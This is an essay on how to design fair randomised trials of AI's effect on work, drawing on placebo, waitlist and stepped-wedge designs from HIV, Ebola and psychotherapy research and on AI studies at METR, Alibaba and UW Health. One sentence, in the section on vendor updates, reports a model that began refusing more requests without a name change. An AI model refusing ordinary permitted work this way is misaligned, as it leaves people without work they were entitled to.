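In 1986, researchers gave 282 people with AIDS either the antiviral drug AZT or a placebo, as Gay in the 80s' *HIV/AIDS* (2020) recounts. A doctor who treated HIV patients at the time writes in the HIV magazine POZ that 19 people on the placebo had died after an average of about 120 days, compared with one on AZT. The researchers ended the placebo arm early and offered everyone the drug.

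In AIDS drug trials of this period, some participants shared their pills or had them tested to find out what they were taking, and others got the drug elsewhere. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Balancing Scientific Rigor and Humanitarian Concerns in Medical Trials* (1989), a patient called Schmidt says he secretly took AZT while in a placebo group. He had asked what the study's "end point" was and learned that it meant his death. Researchers found AZT in his blood and removed him from the trial.

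Sharing pills protects the individual but makes the drug look less effective. Suppose a full dose cuts the risk of death from 20% to 10%, and half a dose cuts it to 15%. If half the people in each group split their pills with someone in the other, the risk becomes 12.5% in the drug group and 17.5% in the placebo group. The apparent benefit falls from 10 percentage points to 5, and a useful drug may look too weak to approve. Removing people like Schmidt can also bias the comparison, since people who seek out a drug may be sicker or better informed than those who don't.

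The activist group ACT UP declared in *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* that its members would join trials, but only those that provided treatment for the condition under study, and demanded that people with AIDS help design them. That demand had a scientific justification as well as a moral one, because a protocol that participants won't follow produces poor data, however well designed it seems.

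The AZT result also showed less than many patients supposed, because it came from a few months of data on people with AIDS. The Independent's *The rise and fall of AZT* reports that by March 1987 almost everyone with AIDS wanted the drug, as did many people who had HIV but not AIDS. Michael Cottrell, who was in the second group, took it for months despite headaches, nausea and muscle fatigue, although the data could not show whether he would benefit.

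### Being sure that AI helps

A developer who is certain that AI helps has good reason to decline a trial. But under Freedman's rule, one person's certainty doesn't make the trial unethical, and participants have been wrong before. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Medical innovators have also been wrong. Worrall cites a 1977 review of published trials in surgery and anaesthesia, in which only 49% of new treatments proved better than the standard ones, though their inventors had usually been sure they would.

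The same METR trial exposes a weakness in Freedman's rule. The experts who forecast its result had also expected AI to save a lot of time. If equipoise depended on how many experts disagree, there might have been too little of it to justify a trial whose result surprised nearly everyone. Freedman would answer that a preference counts only when it rests on public evidence that would convince the profession. Worrall agrees that evidence matters more than conviction, but he doesn't think all good evidence comes from randomised trials. Surgeons adopted appendix removal for acute appendicitis without one, and he considers the evidence for it strong. A control group would similarly add very little for some uses of AI, such as giving someone who reads no Japanese a usable translation of a Japanese contract in a minute.

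Most uplift researchers probably don't need equipoise at all. METR is not its participants' doctor and has no duty to give them the best available tools, so Miller and Brody's tests of risk and consent fit its work better. This changes when the researcher also teaches the participants. A lecturer who believes a tutoring system works, and withholds it from half a class, faces something close to the conflict that troubled Fried.

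In studies of misuse, providing the treatment poses a greater ethical risk than withholding it. In Hong and colleagues' virus laboratory trial, no one had a duty to give AI to the novices who went without it, and the greater risk came from giving the other group models without safety classifiers.

### What a week without AI costs

Suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs for her work by 18%, METR's shaky estimate for the returning developers in its second trial. In a 40-hour week without AI, she would finish 82% of her usual work and need 7.2 hours with AI the following week to catch up. If AI instead makes her three times as fast, the median answer in METR's survey, she would finish only a third of her usual work and need almost 27 hours to catch up.

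A salaried worker who gives up AI for a study keeps her pay while her employer loses the output, so the employer ought to agree as well. A freelancer who charges by the job and earns $2,000 in a normal week would lose $360 if working without AI cut her output by 18%, and about $1,330 if it cut her output by two-thirds. Fair compensation therefore depends on the effect that the study is trying to measure. A flat payment of $500 would more than cover the smaller loss but fall $830 short of the larger one. That would be unfair to the people who lose more, and it would bias the estimate because the study would tend to recruit people whom AI helps least.

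Discomfort is harder to assess. Writing routine code by hand is tedious for someone out of the habit, but a week of it is closer to an untreated headache than to an untreated infection. Damage to someone's standing at work could last longer. An employee who gives up AI while colleagues keep using it will look slow, and may miss a deadline that matters to a client. To limit this damage, managers can leave those weeks out of appraisals, or a whole team can give up AI together.

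Losing access to AI for a week is nothing like what babies in the UK trial's control group faced, which was a 59% risk of death, compared with 32% in the treatment group. Money can replace a freelancer's lost income, and a participant who finds the week unbearable can switch the AI back on. For adults doing ordinary work, a short AI-free period with fair pay and free consent is not a serious harm, and calling it unethical stretches the medical comparison too far. The case for a six-month ban is much weaker because participants might miss a promotion.

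Consent still needs care. Snowdon, Garcia and Elbourne (1997), in *Making sense of randomization*, interviewed parents who had enrolled critically ill newborns in a trial and found that some had not realised chance played any part in which treatment their baby received. Software developers will understand random assignment, but they may feel less free to refuse if their manager proposes the study, so researchers should take consent privately and not tell the manager who declined.

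### When an AI-free group is unfair or pointless

Withholding AI for a study can leave some people unable to do their jobs. A blind employee may rely on it to describe images, and a dyslexic one may use it to draft every email. Students could also be harmed if the AI-free weeks come before an exam that decides their university place, because they can't retake that exam under the same conditions. Researchers can exclude these people, but then the estimate no longer covers them, and they may be among those who benefit most from AI.

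An AI-free control group can also be uninformative even if it harms no one. Under Freedman's second condition, a trial must be able to settle a live disagreement. A software company that will keep its coding agents whatever the result has no such disagreement about whether to use AI, though it may have one about which agent to buy. Heynemann and colleagues describe a related problem in cancer trials that run for years, where standard treatment improves and the control arm ends up receiving care that hospitals no longer give. Developers who say nobody works without AI any more are raising the same objection to an AI-free control group.

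That developer is right about the company's decision but not about other people's decisions. Miller and Brody observed of antidepressants that more than one question about the same treatment can be worth asking. Similarly, a regulator who wants to know whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, or a ministry estimating how AI has changed productivity, may still need the comparison with no AI.

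### Whose uncertainty has gone, and about what?

Before dropping or defending an AI-free group, researchers should establish who is no longer uncertain, and about which outcome. Freedman noted that doctors weigh effectiveness, side effects and other factors when choosing treatments, so certainty about one doesn't settle the choice. According to Heynemann and colleagues, when patients and referring doctors in cancer trials are no longer uncertain, recruitment can suffer and people may leave the standard-treatment arm early, even if experts remain divided. Those effects threaten the trial's validity even before withholding the treatment becomes an ethical problem.

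For experienced developers in 2026, the direction of AI's effect on speed may be close to settled, though its size is not. The effect on quality is less certain, given the rise in bugs and review time that Faros AI recorded. The experiments on learning by Contractor and Reyes and by Shen and Tamkin found opposite effects. The biology trial left much doubt about risk.

Researchers studying learning could tell participants that AI would probably get them through the exercises faster, but that it's unclear whether they would remember as much a month later. Some people would accept a few weeks without AI to help find out. Those who care only about speed may still refuse, and researchers will have to offer them something else, such as guaranteed access to AI after a short wait.

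## Waitlist trials: giving AI to everyone, but to some later

In a waitlist trial, everyone who joins is promised the treatment, and only the order in which they get it is random. Researchers have long used the design in mental health, and some companies now test AI tools on their staff in much the same way.

### How a wait creates a control group

Researchers enrol people who want the tool and record how they perform without it. They randomly assign half to start at once and half to start on a later date. Just before that date, they measure both groups again, and the difference between the groups is the estimated effect. Then everyone gets access. If several groups start one after another on different dates, the design is called a stepped-wedge trial.

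Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to 100 of its 200 support staff in March and to the other 100 eight weeks later. In the eighth week, people in the first group close 23 cases each and people in the second close 20, so AI adds 3 cases a week. By August everyone closes 25. Because nobody is left without AI, the company can't tell how much of the rise from 23 to 25 came from practice with AI and how much came from something else, such as a simpler refund policy. If the first group were still one case ahead in June, that gap would show only the effect of starting eight weeks earlier.

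A waitlist trial can measure the effect of access only over the waiting period. To learn whether a year of AI use erodes people's skills, researchers would need a year-long wait, which few volunteers would accept. Too short a wait is also a problem, because people may be slower with a tool while they are still learning it.

### Two trials that made people wait

Between 2012 and 2014, the PROUD trial in England enrolled gay men and other men who have sex with men to test a daily pill that prevents HIV infection. Placebo trials had already shown that the drug worked, but they couldn't show whether men who knew they were protected would take more risks and cancel out the benefit, because participants in a placebo trial don't know which pill they are taking. In PROUD, 275 men could start the drug at once and 269 had to wait a year (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016, *Pre-exposure prophylaxis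 to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*).

Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the deferred group. The rates were 1.2 and 9.0 infections per 100 person-years, a reduction of 86% (90% confidence interval 64% to 96%). The organisers had planned this trial only as a pilot for one of 5,000 people. In October 2014 the committee monitoring the data warned them of the gap, and a week later the organisers asked clinics to offer the drug to the 163 men who were still waiting. Without the wait, about three of the deferred men would have caught HIV instead of 20, assuming they had the immediate group's infection rate.

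Researchers kept following the men until October 2016. *Electronic health records to capture primary outcome measures* explains that the later data allowed a before-and-after comparison within the deferred group, but that the randomised comparison had ended.

The Ebola trial in Guinea used a much shorter delay. *The ring vaccination trial* (2015) explains that a placebo was unacceptable because it would have left high-risk people unprotected despite a promising vaccine. Whenever a laboratory confirmed a case, the team listed the patient's contacts and those people's contacts, a group it called a ring. It then drew lots to decide whether to vaccinate the ring's willing adults immediately or 21 days later. About 95% of people who catch Ebola fall ill within 21 days, so the organisers expected that delay to be long enough to show an effect.

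*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) gives the final results for 51 immediate and 47 delayed rings, with about 4,500 people in each arm. In the first ten days, almost the same number of eligible people fell ill in each arm (20 and 21), many of them presumably infected before the vaccine could protect them. The researchers had decided in advance to count only later cases. There were none among people vaccinated immediately and 16 among eligible people in the delayed rings. On 31 July 2015, on the advice of an independent board, the organisers stopped randomising and began offering every new ring immediate vaccination.

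Comparing none with 16 is slightly unfair, because the first figure covers only people who accepted the vaccine, while the second covers everyone who was eligible, including those who would have refused. People in the delayed rings also had a second chance to consent on day 21, which was too late for anyone who had already fallen ill. If we count only the people in the delayed rings who agreed on the first day, the comparison is ten cases against none. When Henao-Restrepo and colleagues compared everyone in the rings, vaccinated or not, the reduction was 65%.

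AI researchers could easily make the same mistake. Employees who volunteer for a tool on the first day probably differ from those who ask for it after watching colleagues use it for two months. Researchers should therefore get everyone's agreement before they draw lots, and include everyone who agreed in the comparison.

PROUD also attracted the kind of people METR's second trial lost. Men in the deferred group caught HIV at about seven times the rate estimated nationally for men attending sexual health clinics, and McCormack and colleagues infer that the offer of the drug drew those most likely to benefit. Men who wanted the drug had few other ways to get it, so joining PROUD improved their chances of getting it, whereas joining METR's trial meant giving up AI for some tasks.

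### What people do while they wait

People in the control group of a waitlist trial know they will get AI later, and this can change how they behave. Suppose AI lets an employee write 12 reports a month instead of 10.

| What the waiting staff do | Reports with AI | Reports while waiting | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work as usual | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Put one report off until the tool arrives | 12 | 9 | 3 |
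| Use a public chatbot and write one extra report | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Resentment can have the same effect as postponement, if people who feel cheated by the draw stop trying.

Most of the evidence that being on a waiting list makes people less likely to improve comes from psychotherapy. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014) pooled 49 trials on depression. The odds of a marked improvement were 2.9 times as high for people who got no treatment as for people on a waiting list, though the difference did not hold after attempts to correct for unpublished trials. *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos, Furukawa et al., 2021) did the same with 123 trials and found a ratio of 1.93 (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 2.86). If 20% of people on a waiting list improved, that ratio would mean about 33% of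 untreated people improved. A therapy that helped 50% would then seem to add 30 percentage points in a waitlist trial but only 17 in a trial with an untreated group.

Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, used 333 trials to examine why therapy looks more effective against waiting lists than against usual care. Its advantage was 0.95 standard deviations over waiting lists and 0.63 over usual care. Patients who had therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, but those on waiting lists improved by only 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for those in usual care. Some of that difference must come from the benefit of usual care, so the difference doesn't prove that waiting did harm.

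These comparisons are largely indirect, because they compare the control group of one trial with that of another. Cochrane's *Control interventions in randomised trials for people with a mental health disorder*, a 2022 review, found only one trial that directly compared a waiting list with no treatment, and could get no usable data from it.

Two experiments isolated the effect of being told to wait. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, sent 185 problem drinkers the same personal feedback on their drinking. They told half that this was the treatment and half that the treatment would come in four weeks. None of the three planned measures of drinking differed clearly between the groups overall. But among people already trying to cut down, those told to wait averaged 21.4 drinks a week at the end,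 compared with 14.5 for those told the feedback was the treatment.

A far larger experiment of the same kind, *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* (2024), randomised 3,388 people who had looked for help online. Those told they had immediate access drank 5% less than those told to wait, but the interval ran from 17% less to 8% more, and only 954 people supplied data after a month. Waiting probably slows some people's improvement, though by less than the psychotherapy figures imply.

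Postponement may be a bigger problem at work than in therapy, because an employee can put off a dull report until next month without anyone noticing. Researchers can limit it by setting tasks with deadlines inside the waiting period, or measure it by counting each group's backlog when the period ends.

When people in the waiting group start early, they bias the result the other way. Gafos, Brodnicki and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability of an open-label wait-listed trial design*, interviewed 25 PROUD participants. Two had obtained the drug elsewhere during their deferred year. Another was "incandescent with rage" when he was assigned to the deferred group, so he enrolled again at a different clinic and was assigned to the immediate one. Such cases may have made the drug look less effective than it is. In *Two in one*, a trial of an online programme for chronic pain and depression, the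 waiting group improved notably, and the researchers suggest that some members had found other treatment. Someone waiting for an AI tool can open a rival chatbot in seconds. If researchers know who did so, they can correct for it under some further assumptions.

People also have less reason to stay in touch with a study that has given them nothing yet. In PROUD, 82% of the immediate group completed the questionnaire on the trial itself, compared with 71% of the deferred group. Missing data was much less of a problem for the infection results, because they came from routine clinic tests that covered at least 90% of the expected follow-up time in both groups. For the same reason, an AI trial at a company should rely on records the company already keeps.

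### Four weeks at Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a trial with this structure among its human customer-service agents, who answer shoppers' messages about refunds and returns. Ni, Wang and colleagues analyse the results in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). The trial covered 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, 2,895 of them had an AI assistant and 3,045 did not. On 20 February the company gave it to everyone. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

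| Outcome | Effect of access to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 8.2% shorter (3.2 seconds) |
| Length of the whole chat | 1.1% shorter (5.7 seconds) |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.042 points higher |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 1.2 percentage points lower |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No change |

These effects are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions had effects roughly four times as large. The assistant made service a little faster and more pleasant but didn't help agents solve more problems, perhaps because it didn't give them any new power to grant refunds or exchanges.

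The effects also differed between low-rated and high-rated agents. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the trial. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and slightly more customers came back with the same problem. Top agents who used the assistant spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages, so Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted how they handled several customers at once. The size of the difference calls for some caution, because agents with unusually bad or good ratings one month tend to move back toward their usual ratings the next, with or without AI. Comparing them with control agents who started from similar ratings removes this drift, but any that remained would produce the same pattern.

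The setting avoided some of the usual problems with waiting. Agents couldn't postpone work until they got the assistant, because customers were already typing. Most agents worked from home, which probably limited how much the control group picked up from colleagues with the assistant. But use of the assistant was still rising when the four weeks ended, so its effect may have grown later, and after 20 February there was no control group to measure that against. The results also date from early 2024 and concern an assistant Alibaba built in 2023, so they are a poor guide to what current systems would do for the same staff.

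A longer trial may show more about lasting effects. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) is a registered study of thousands of sales and support staff at a large technology firm. The firm randomly gave some of them a set of AI tools for several quarters in 2024 and 2025 before extending the tools to the whole company. The researchers want to know whether any gains come from workers learning or from less productive workers leaving, which a four-week trial would be too short to show.

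### When people already have the tool

A waitlist works only if people don't already have the tool. A developer who already pays for a coding agent would, if assigned to the deferred group, spend eight weeks without something she uses every day, and then only get it back. Gafos and colleagues put a similar condition on their own finding, concluding that participants generally accepted the wait "in an environment where PrEP was not available". Even then, 74% of those who answered the questionnaire thought the risk of being deferred might put other men off.

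In 2026 a waitlist trial still suits a tool that only an employer can supply, such as an assistant connected to the company's own customer records. But if staff on the waitlist keep using a public chatbot, the trial measures what the new tool adds to that chatbot. Researchers could look for people who use no AI, perhaps because their employer forbids it. A waitlist trial could measure AI's effect on them quite well, but they may do different work from the developers who turned METR down, so researchers could not assume the result applies to those developers.

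## Stepped-wedge trials: introducing AI group by group

A company with twelve support offices may not be able to train all its staff on a new AI assistant in the same month. It can instead extend the waitlist into a stepped-wedge trial, introducing the assistant to a few offices at a time, in random order, and measuring the work of all twelve throughout. Four groups of three offices would follow this schedule, where 0 means working without the assistant and 1 means working with it:

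| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Group D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The design goes back to the Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study of the 1980s, which introduced hepatitis B vaccination for infants in stages because health teams could not start everywhere at once. *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Hussey and Hughes, 2007) cites that study and sets out what became the standard way to plan and analyse such trials. *The stepped wedge trial design*, a systematic review, notes that researchers can randomise individuals instead of whole groups.

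### Why not just compare before and after?

Every office works both without the assistant and with it, but comparing each office only with its own past can mix the assistant's effect with other changes over time. Suppose each staff member closes 20 cases a week in period 1. The company keeps simplifying its refund rules, which lets everyone close one more case a week in each new period. The assistant adds another 2 cases a week.

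| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| Group B | 20 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| Group C | 20 | 21 | 22 | 25 | 26 |
| Group D | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 26 |

Group B averages 20.5 cases before it gets the assistant and 25 afterwards, an apparent gain of 4.5. The other three groups also gain exactly 4.5, but this agreement doesn't confirm that the assistant caused the whole gain, because the refund rules account for 2.5 of those cases in every group. An assistant with no effect would have seemed to add 2.5 cases. Hussey and Hughes show that the size of this error doesn't depend on how well the treatment works.

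Comparing offices on the same dates avoids the problem. In period 3, groups A and B close 24 cases and groups C and D close 22, so the assistant adds 2. Hussey and Hughes combine both kinds of comparison in one equation, which for this company would be:

Y = μ + office effect + period effect + θX + error

Y is the average number of cases per person in one office in one period, and μ is the general level. The office effect is how far that office is always above or below the others. The period effect covers anything that changes for all offices at once, such as the refund rules. X is the 0 or 1 from the schedule, so θ is the effect of the assistant. The error is chance variation.

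The period effect removes only changes that all the offices share. If one office loses its most difficult customer just as it starts using the assistant, the estimate of the assistant's effect includes the resulting improvement.

### Offices, steps and precision

Hussey and Hughes also give a formula for the variance of the estimated effect, which tells researchers before they start whether the trial is big enough:

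Var(θ) = Iσ²(σ² + Tτ²) ÷ [(IU − W)σ² + (U² + ITU − TW − IV)τ²]

Here I is the number of offices and T is the number of periods. τ² is the variance between offices, and σ² is the chance variance of one office's average in one period. U is the total number of ones in the schedule. To get W, researchers count the ones in each period, square each count and add up the squares. V is the same sum with the ones counted by office.

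Suppose each of the twelve offices has 25 people, whose weekly totals vary with a standard deviation of 5 cases. Then σ² is 5²/25 = 1. If the offices themselves differ with a standard deviation of 1 case, τ² is also 1. Each row of the schedule stands for three offices, so U = 30, W = 270 and V = 90, and

Var(θ) = 12 × 1 × (1 + 5) ÷ [(360 − 270) + (900 + 1,800 − 1,350 − 1,080)] = 72 ÷ 360 = 0.2

The standard error is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45 cases, so a 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.9 cases either side of the estimate. The company would almost certainly detect an effect of 2 cases a week, but would have only a 61% chance of detecting an effect of 1. Other plans give different results:

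| Plan | Standard error, in cases a week |
|---|---|
| 12 offices, four steps, five periods | 0.45 |
| 24 offices, four steps, five periods | 0.32 |
| 12 offices, two steps, three periods | 0.67 |
| 12 offices, one at a time, 13 periods | 0.27 |
| 12 offices, four steps, but offices differ twice as much | 0.46 |

Adding steps helps a great deal, mainly because each step adds a round of measurement. But with four-week periods, introducing the assistant one office at a time takes a year.

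The last row shows the effect of a stronger correlation within offices. People in the same office tend to perform alike because they share a manager and the same customers. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that lies between offices, which is 1/26 (about 0.04) in the first plan and 4/29 (about 0.14) in the last. The increase barely affects the stepped-wedge trial, because each office also serves as its own comparison. But in a conventional trial that gave six offices the assistant and six nothing for all five periods, with no earlier data on the offices, it would raise the standard error from 0.63 to 1.18.

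The formula behind these figures assumes that all offices follow the same trend. If they don't, the trial is less precise than calculated. The formula also treats the 25 people in each period as a fresh sample. Measuring the same people every time usually makes a trial more precise, because lasting differences between them cancel out.

### An effect that changes with practice

The equation has a single θ, so it assumes the assistant's effect is constant from the first period of use. But staff may need weeks to learn when to trust the suggestions, or may use them eagerly at first and then lose interest.

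Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out what the standard analysis estimates in such cases. One might expect something close to the average effect over the trial. The estimate is in fact a weighted sum of the effects after one period of use, two periods and so on, and some of the weights can be negative. With Q start dates, the weight on the effect after s periods is

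w(s) = 6(s − Q − 1)[(1 + 2φQ)s − (1 + φ + φQ)Q] ÷ [Q(Q + 1)(φQ² + 2Q − φQ − 2)]

where φ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). The twelve-office trial has Q = 4 and φ = 0.5, which gives the weights in the top row below. The other rows are invented effects, in cases a week, that all average 2.

| Periods of use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.15 | |
| Steady effect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
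| Staff learn slowly | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.45 |
| Novelty wears off | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.05 |

If staff are slow to learn how to use the assistant, the estimate is negative even though the assistant never makes anyone slower. If the novelty wears off, the estimate is higher than the effect was at any point.

The error arises because the analysis compares offices that are just getting the assistant with offices that already have it. When group D starts in period 5, the offices in groups A, B and C are still improving with practice. The equation has no term for practice, so part of that improvement ends up in the period effect, as if every office would have improved anyway. Group D has only just started and falls short of this inflated trend, which lowers the estimate of the assistant's effect.

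A low correlation within offices can still produce a high φ. Kenny and colleagues calculate that an intraclass correlation of 0.05 gives a φ of 0.72 when each group has 50 people.

They propose replacing θ with a separate effect for each length of exposure, with θ₁ for offices in their first period with the assistant, θ₂ for those in their second, and so on. Researchers can then report the average of these effects, or the last one if they want to know what experienced users gain, but they should choose in advance. In simulations with 24 groups and seven periods, estimating separate effects removed the bias found in the standard analysis.

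This makes the estimates less precise. In the twelve-office trial, the standard error of the average effect rises from 0.45 to 0.65. For the effect after four periods it reaches 1.09, because only group A has the assistant for that long. The company can reduce the uncertainty by measuring for one more period after everyone has the assistant, so that group B also reaches four periods. It can also assume that the effect levels off after, say, two periods, if it has good reason to think so. Hussey and Hughes recommend making each period long enough for the full effect to appear, which is practical if staff learn in weeks but not if they are still improving after a year.

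### When the vendor updates the model

Practice isn't the only thing that can change the effect. Suppose the assistant adds 2 cases a week until period 4, when its vendor installs a better model and the gain rises to 4. The update changes nothing for offices that are still waiting, so the period effect, which is the same for every office, cannot account for it. In the twelve-office trial, the standard analysis gives the effects in periods 2, 3, 4 and 5 weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The estimate is therefore

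0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0 × 4 = 2.6

which describes neither the old model nor the new one. The last weight is zero because every office has the assistant by period 5. An update that arrived then would leave the estimate at 2, even if it doubled the assistant's value.

Estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure doesn't solve this. No office reaches its third period of use before the update, so the gain from the better model would look like a benefit of practice. Kenny and colleagues explicitly leave out effects that vary with the date, while *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) covers both kinds of change. Researchers who know when the update happened can estimate one effect before it and another after it. But in period 4 only the three offices in group D are still without the assistant, so the estimate for the new model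 depends on a comparison with those three.

Public health researchers have met a similar problem. A change that affects both arms of a conventional trial equally can distort a stepped-wedge trial, depending on how many groups have already switched. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* (Prost, Binik and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with researchers from six stepped-wedge trials. In one, on HIV treatment for pregnant women in Zambia, the official treatment threshold changed during the study, and the researchers kept to the old one. In Burkina Faso, a team testing health insurance adjusted its publicity campaign as it moved from village to village.

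AI vendors make such changes more often. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues in an interview that a model had begun refusing more requests even though its name had not changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. They suggest that an update that reaches all participants at once may leave the comparison sound, although the study then measures a changing system. That is less reassuring in a stepped-wedge trial, because group A may spend half its time with the assistant on the old model while group D never uses that model.

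The simplest protection is to keep the model version fixed throughout the trial. Paskov and colleagues recommend that providers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and label every version clearly. But stepped-wedge trials are slow, and a company that freezes the model for a year will have results only for last year's model. Its staff may also question why they can't use the newer version they have at home.

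A company that doesn't want to freeze the model can let the vendor update the assistant only between periods and estimate a separate effect for each model generation. To measure a new generation well, it needs several groups still waiting when that generation arrives. Alternatively, every office can start with the old model and switch to the new one in random order. Then 0 in the schedule means the old model, nobody has to work without AI, and θ is only the difference between the two models. Neither plan removes the problem of practice. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) shows that the usual single-effect estimate can also be biased when a trial introduces more than one treatment.

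### A trial of AI scribes

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, ran a stepped-wedge trial of a program that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) explains that UW Health could not give the program to everyone at once but guaranteed that all participants would get it. The researchers randomly assigned 66 doctors and other clinicians to three waves over 24 weeks.

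The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that the program reduced exhaustion and disengagement by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) estimated that it saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day, after removing a few extreme values.

They also warn that the vendor could change the program without notice, so it might work differently in week 15 than in week 2. The team therefore checked every two weeks whether time spent on notes, work outside hours and use of the program had shifted among clinicians who had it, compared with those still waiting. The medical news site Consultant360 reports that the team saw no drift in the program's performance.

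That is only mildly reassuring. In a pilot with 20 clinicians, a change to the note template cut the accuracy of diagnostic coding from 79% to 35%. All three monitored measures got worse, but each confidence interval included no change. The full trial had more clinicians, but once the third wave started, all of them had the program, so no comparison group remained.

The hospital would struggle to repeat the trial with the same people. The researchers interviewed ten participants afterwards, and nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the program away.

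### The customer-support rollout of 2020

The best-known staggered introduction of AI at work was not randomised. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant, built on an early OpenAI GPT model, that suggested replies during chats. The rollout took place mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The data cover 3 million chats, and 1,636 of the agents had the assistant at some point.

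Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. But the agents who got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 before they had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents in the same month and location and estimated a gain of 0.47 an hour, or 24%. When they also compared each agent with their own earlier work and allowed for experience in the job, the estimate fell to 0.30, or 15%, the figure people usually quote.

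Agents had to start at different times because only two people gave the three-hour training and the company had bought a limited number of licences. Managers chose the order, so the rollout was not random. They reportedly tried to avoid training a whole team at once, which would have left customers waiting, and this spread the start dates within teams. Comparing agents with their own past removes lasting differences between them, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if managers picked people who were about to improve anyway.

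To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's own start date with the date the first person in their team got the assistant. Team dates depended partly on time zones and training schedules, so they were closer to random, though not actually randomised. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 an hour. The 15% therefore doesn't seem to come from managers favouring promising agents, but the estimate is not very precise, since it nearly doubles under a reasonable alternative method.

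The company had run a small randomised pilot in August 2020, with about 50 agents. The researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the assistant with all their colleagues instead, and found similar gains.

Effects that change over time were less of a worry here, because the gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady. Statistical methods that avoid comparing new users with existing ones mostly gave larger estimates of the gain. Agents who started early benefited about as much as those who started late, although the two groups may have used different versions of the model.

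The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled saw no gain and a slight drop in quality. Ni and colleagues also found a split in speed at Alibaba, where using the assistant made the lowest-rated agents reply about 12% faster and the highest-rated about 9% slower.

When the assistant broke down, agents still did better than they had before they first used it. Measuring uplift by taking the assistant away would therefore have shown a smaller effect than measuring it by introducing the assistant. These results come from a 2020 model, so the 15% is not an estimate of how much AI helps support staff now.

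### Is a delay fairer than a refusal?

Supporters of stepped-wedge trials often argue that the design is fair because everyone benefits in the end. *Effectiveness of an Intervention to Improve HIV Service Delivery*, a paper on a trial in Kazakhstan, gives this reason for using the design, as do 13 of the 31 articles from 2010 to 2014 that Prost and colleagues examined.

Prost and colleagues are not persuaded, and ask why it is acceptable to make people wait for a treatment that works if it is wrong to deny it to them. A stepped-wedge trial that takes longer than a conventional one may leave more people untreated. If the treatment turns out to be useless or harmful, everyone will have had it by the end, unless the organisers look at the results early and stop. Prost and colleagues conclude that researchers still need equipoise, though the uncertainty can be about how large the benefit is,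 or whether it persists in ordinary conditions. They think the best arguments for the design are practical and political. It suits organisations that can't start everywhere at once, and it makes a control group easier to accept.

A stepped-wedge trial of AI at work reduces output if the trial itself causes the delay. If the company could have given all twelve offices the assistant in period 2, the trial makes group B wait one extra period, group C two and group D three. With 75 people in each group, four weeks in each period and a gain of 2 cases per person per week, the company completes 3,600 fewer cases over those six extra periods (6 × 75 × 4 × 2). It should decide whether the results are worth that loss. If the company can train only three offices at a time, the trial loses no cases, because some offices would have to wait anyway. Drawing lots for the order is also fairer than letting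 managers choose their favourites.

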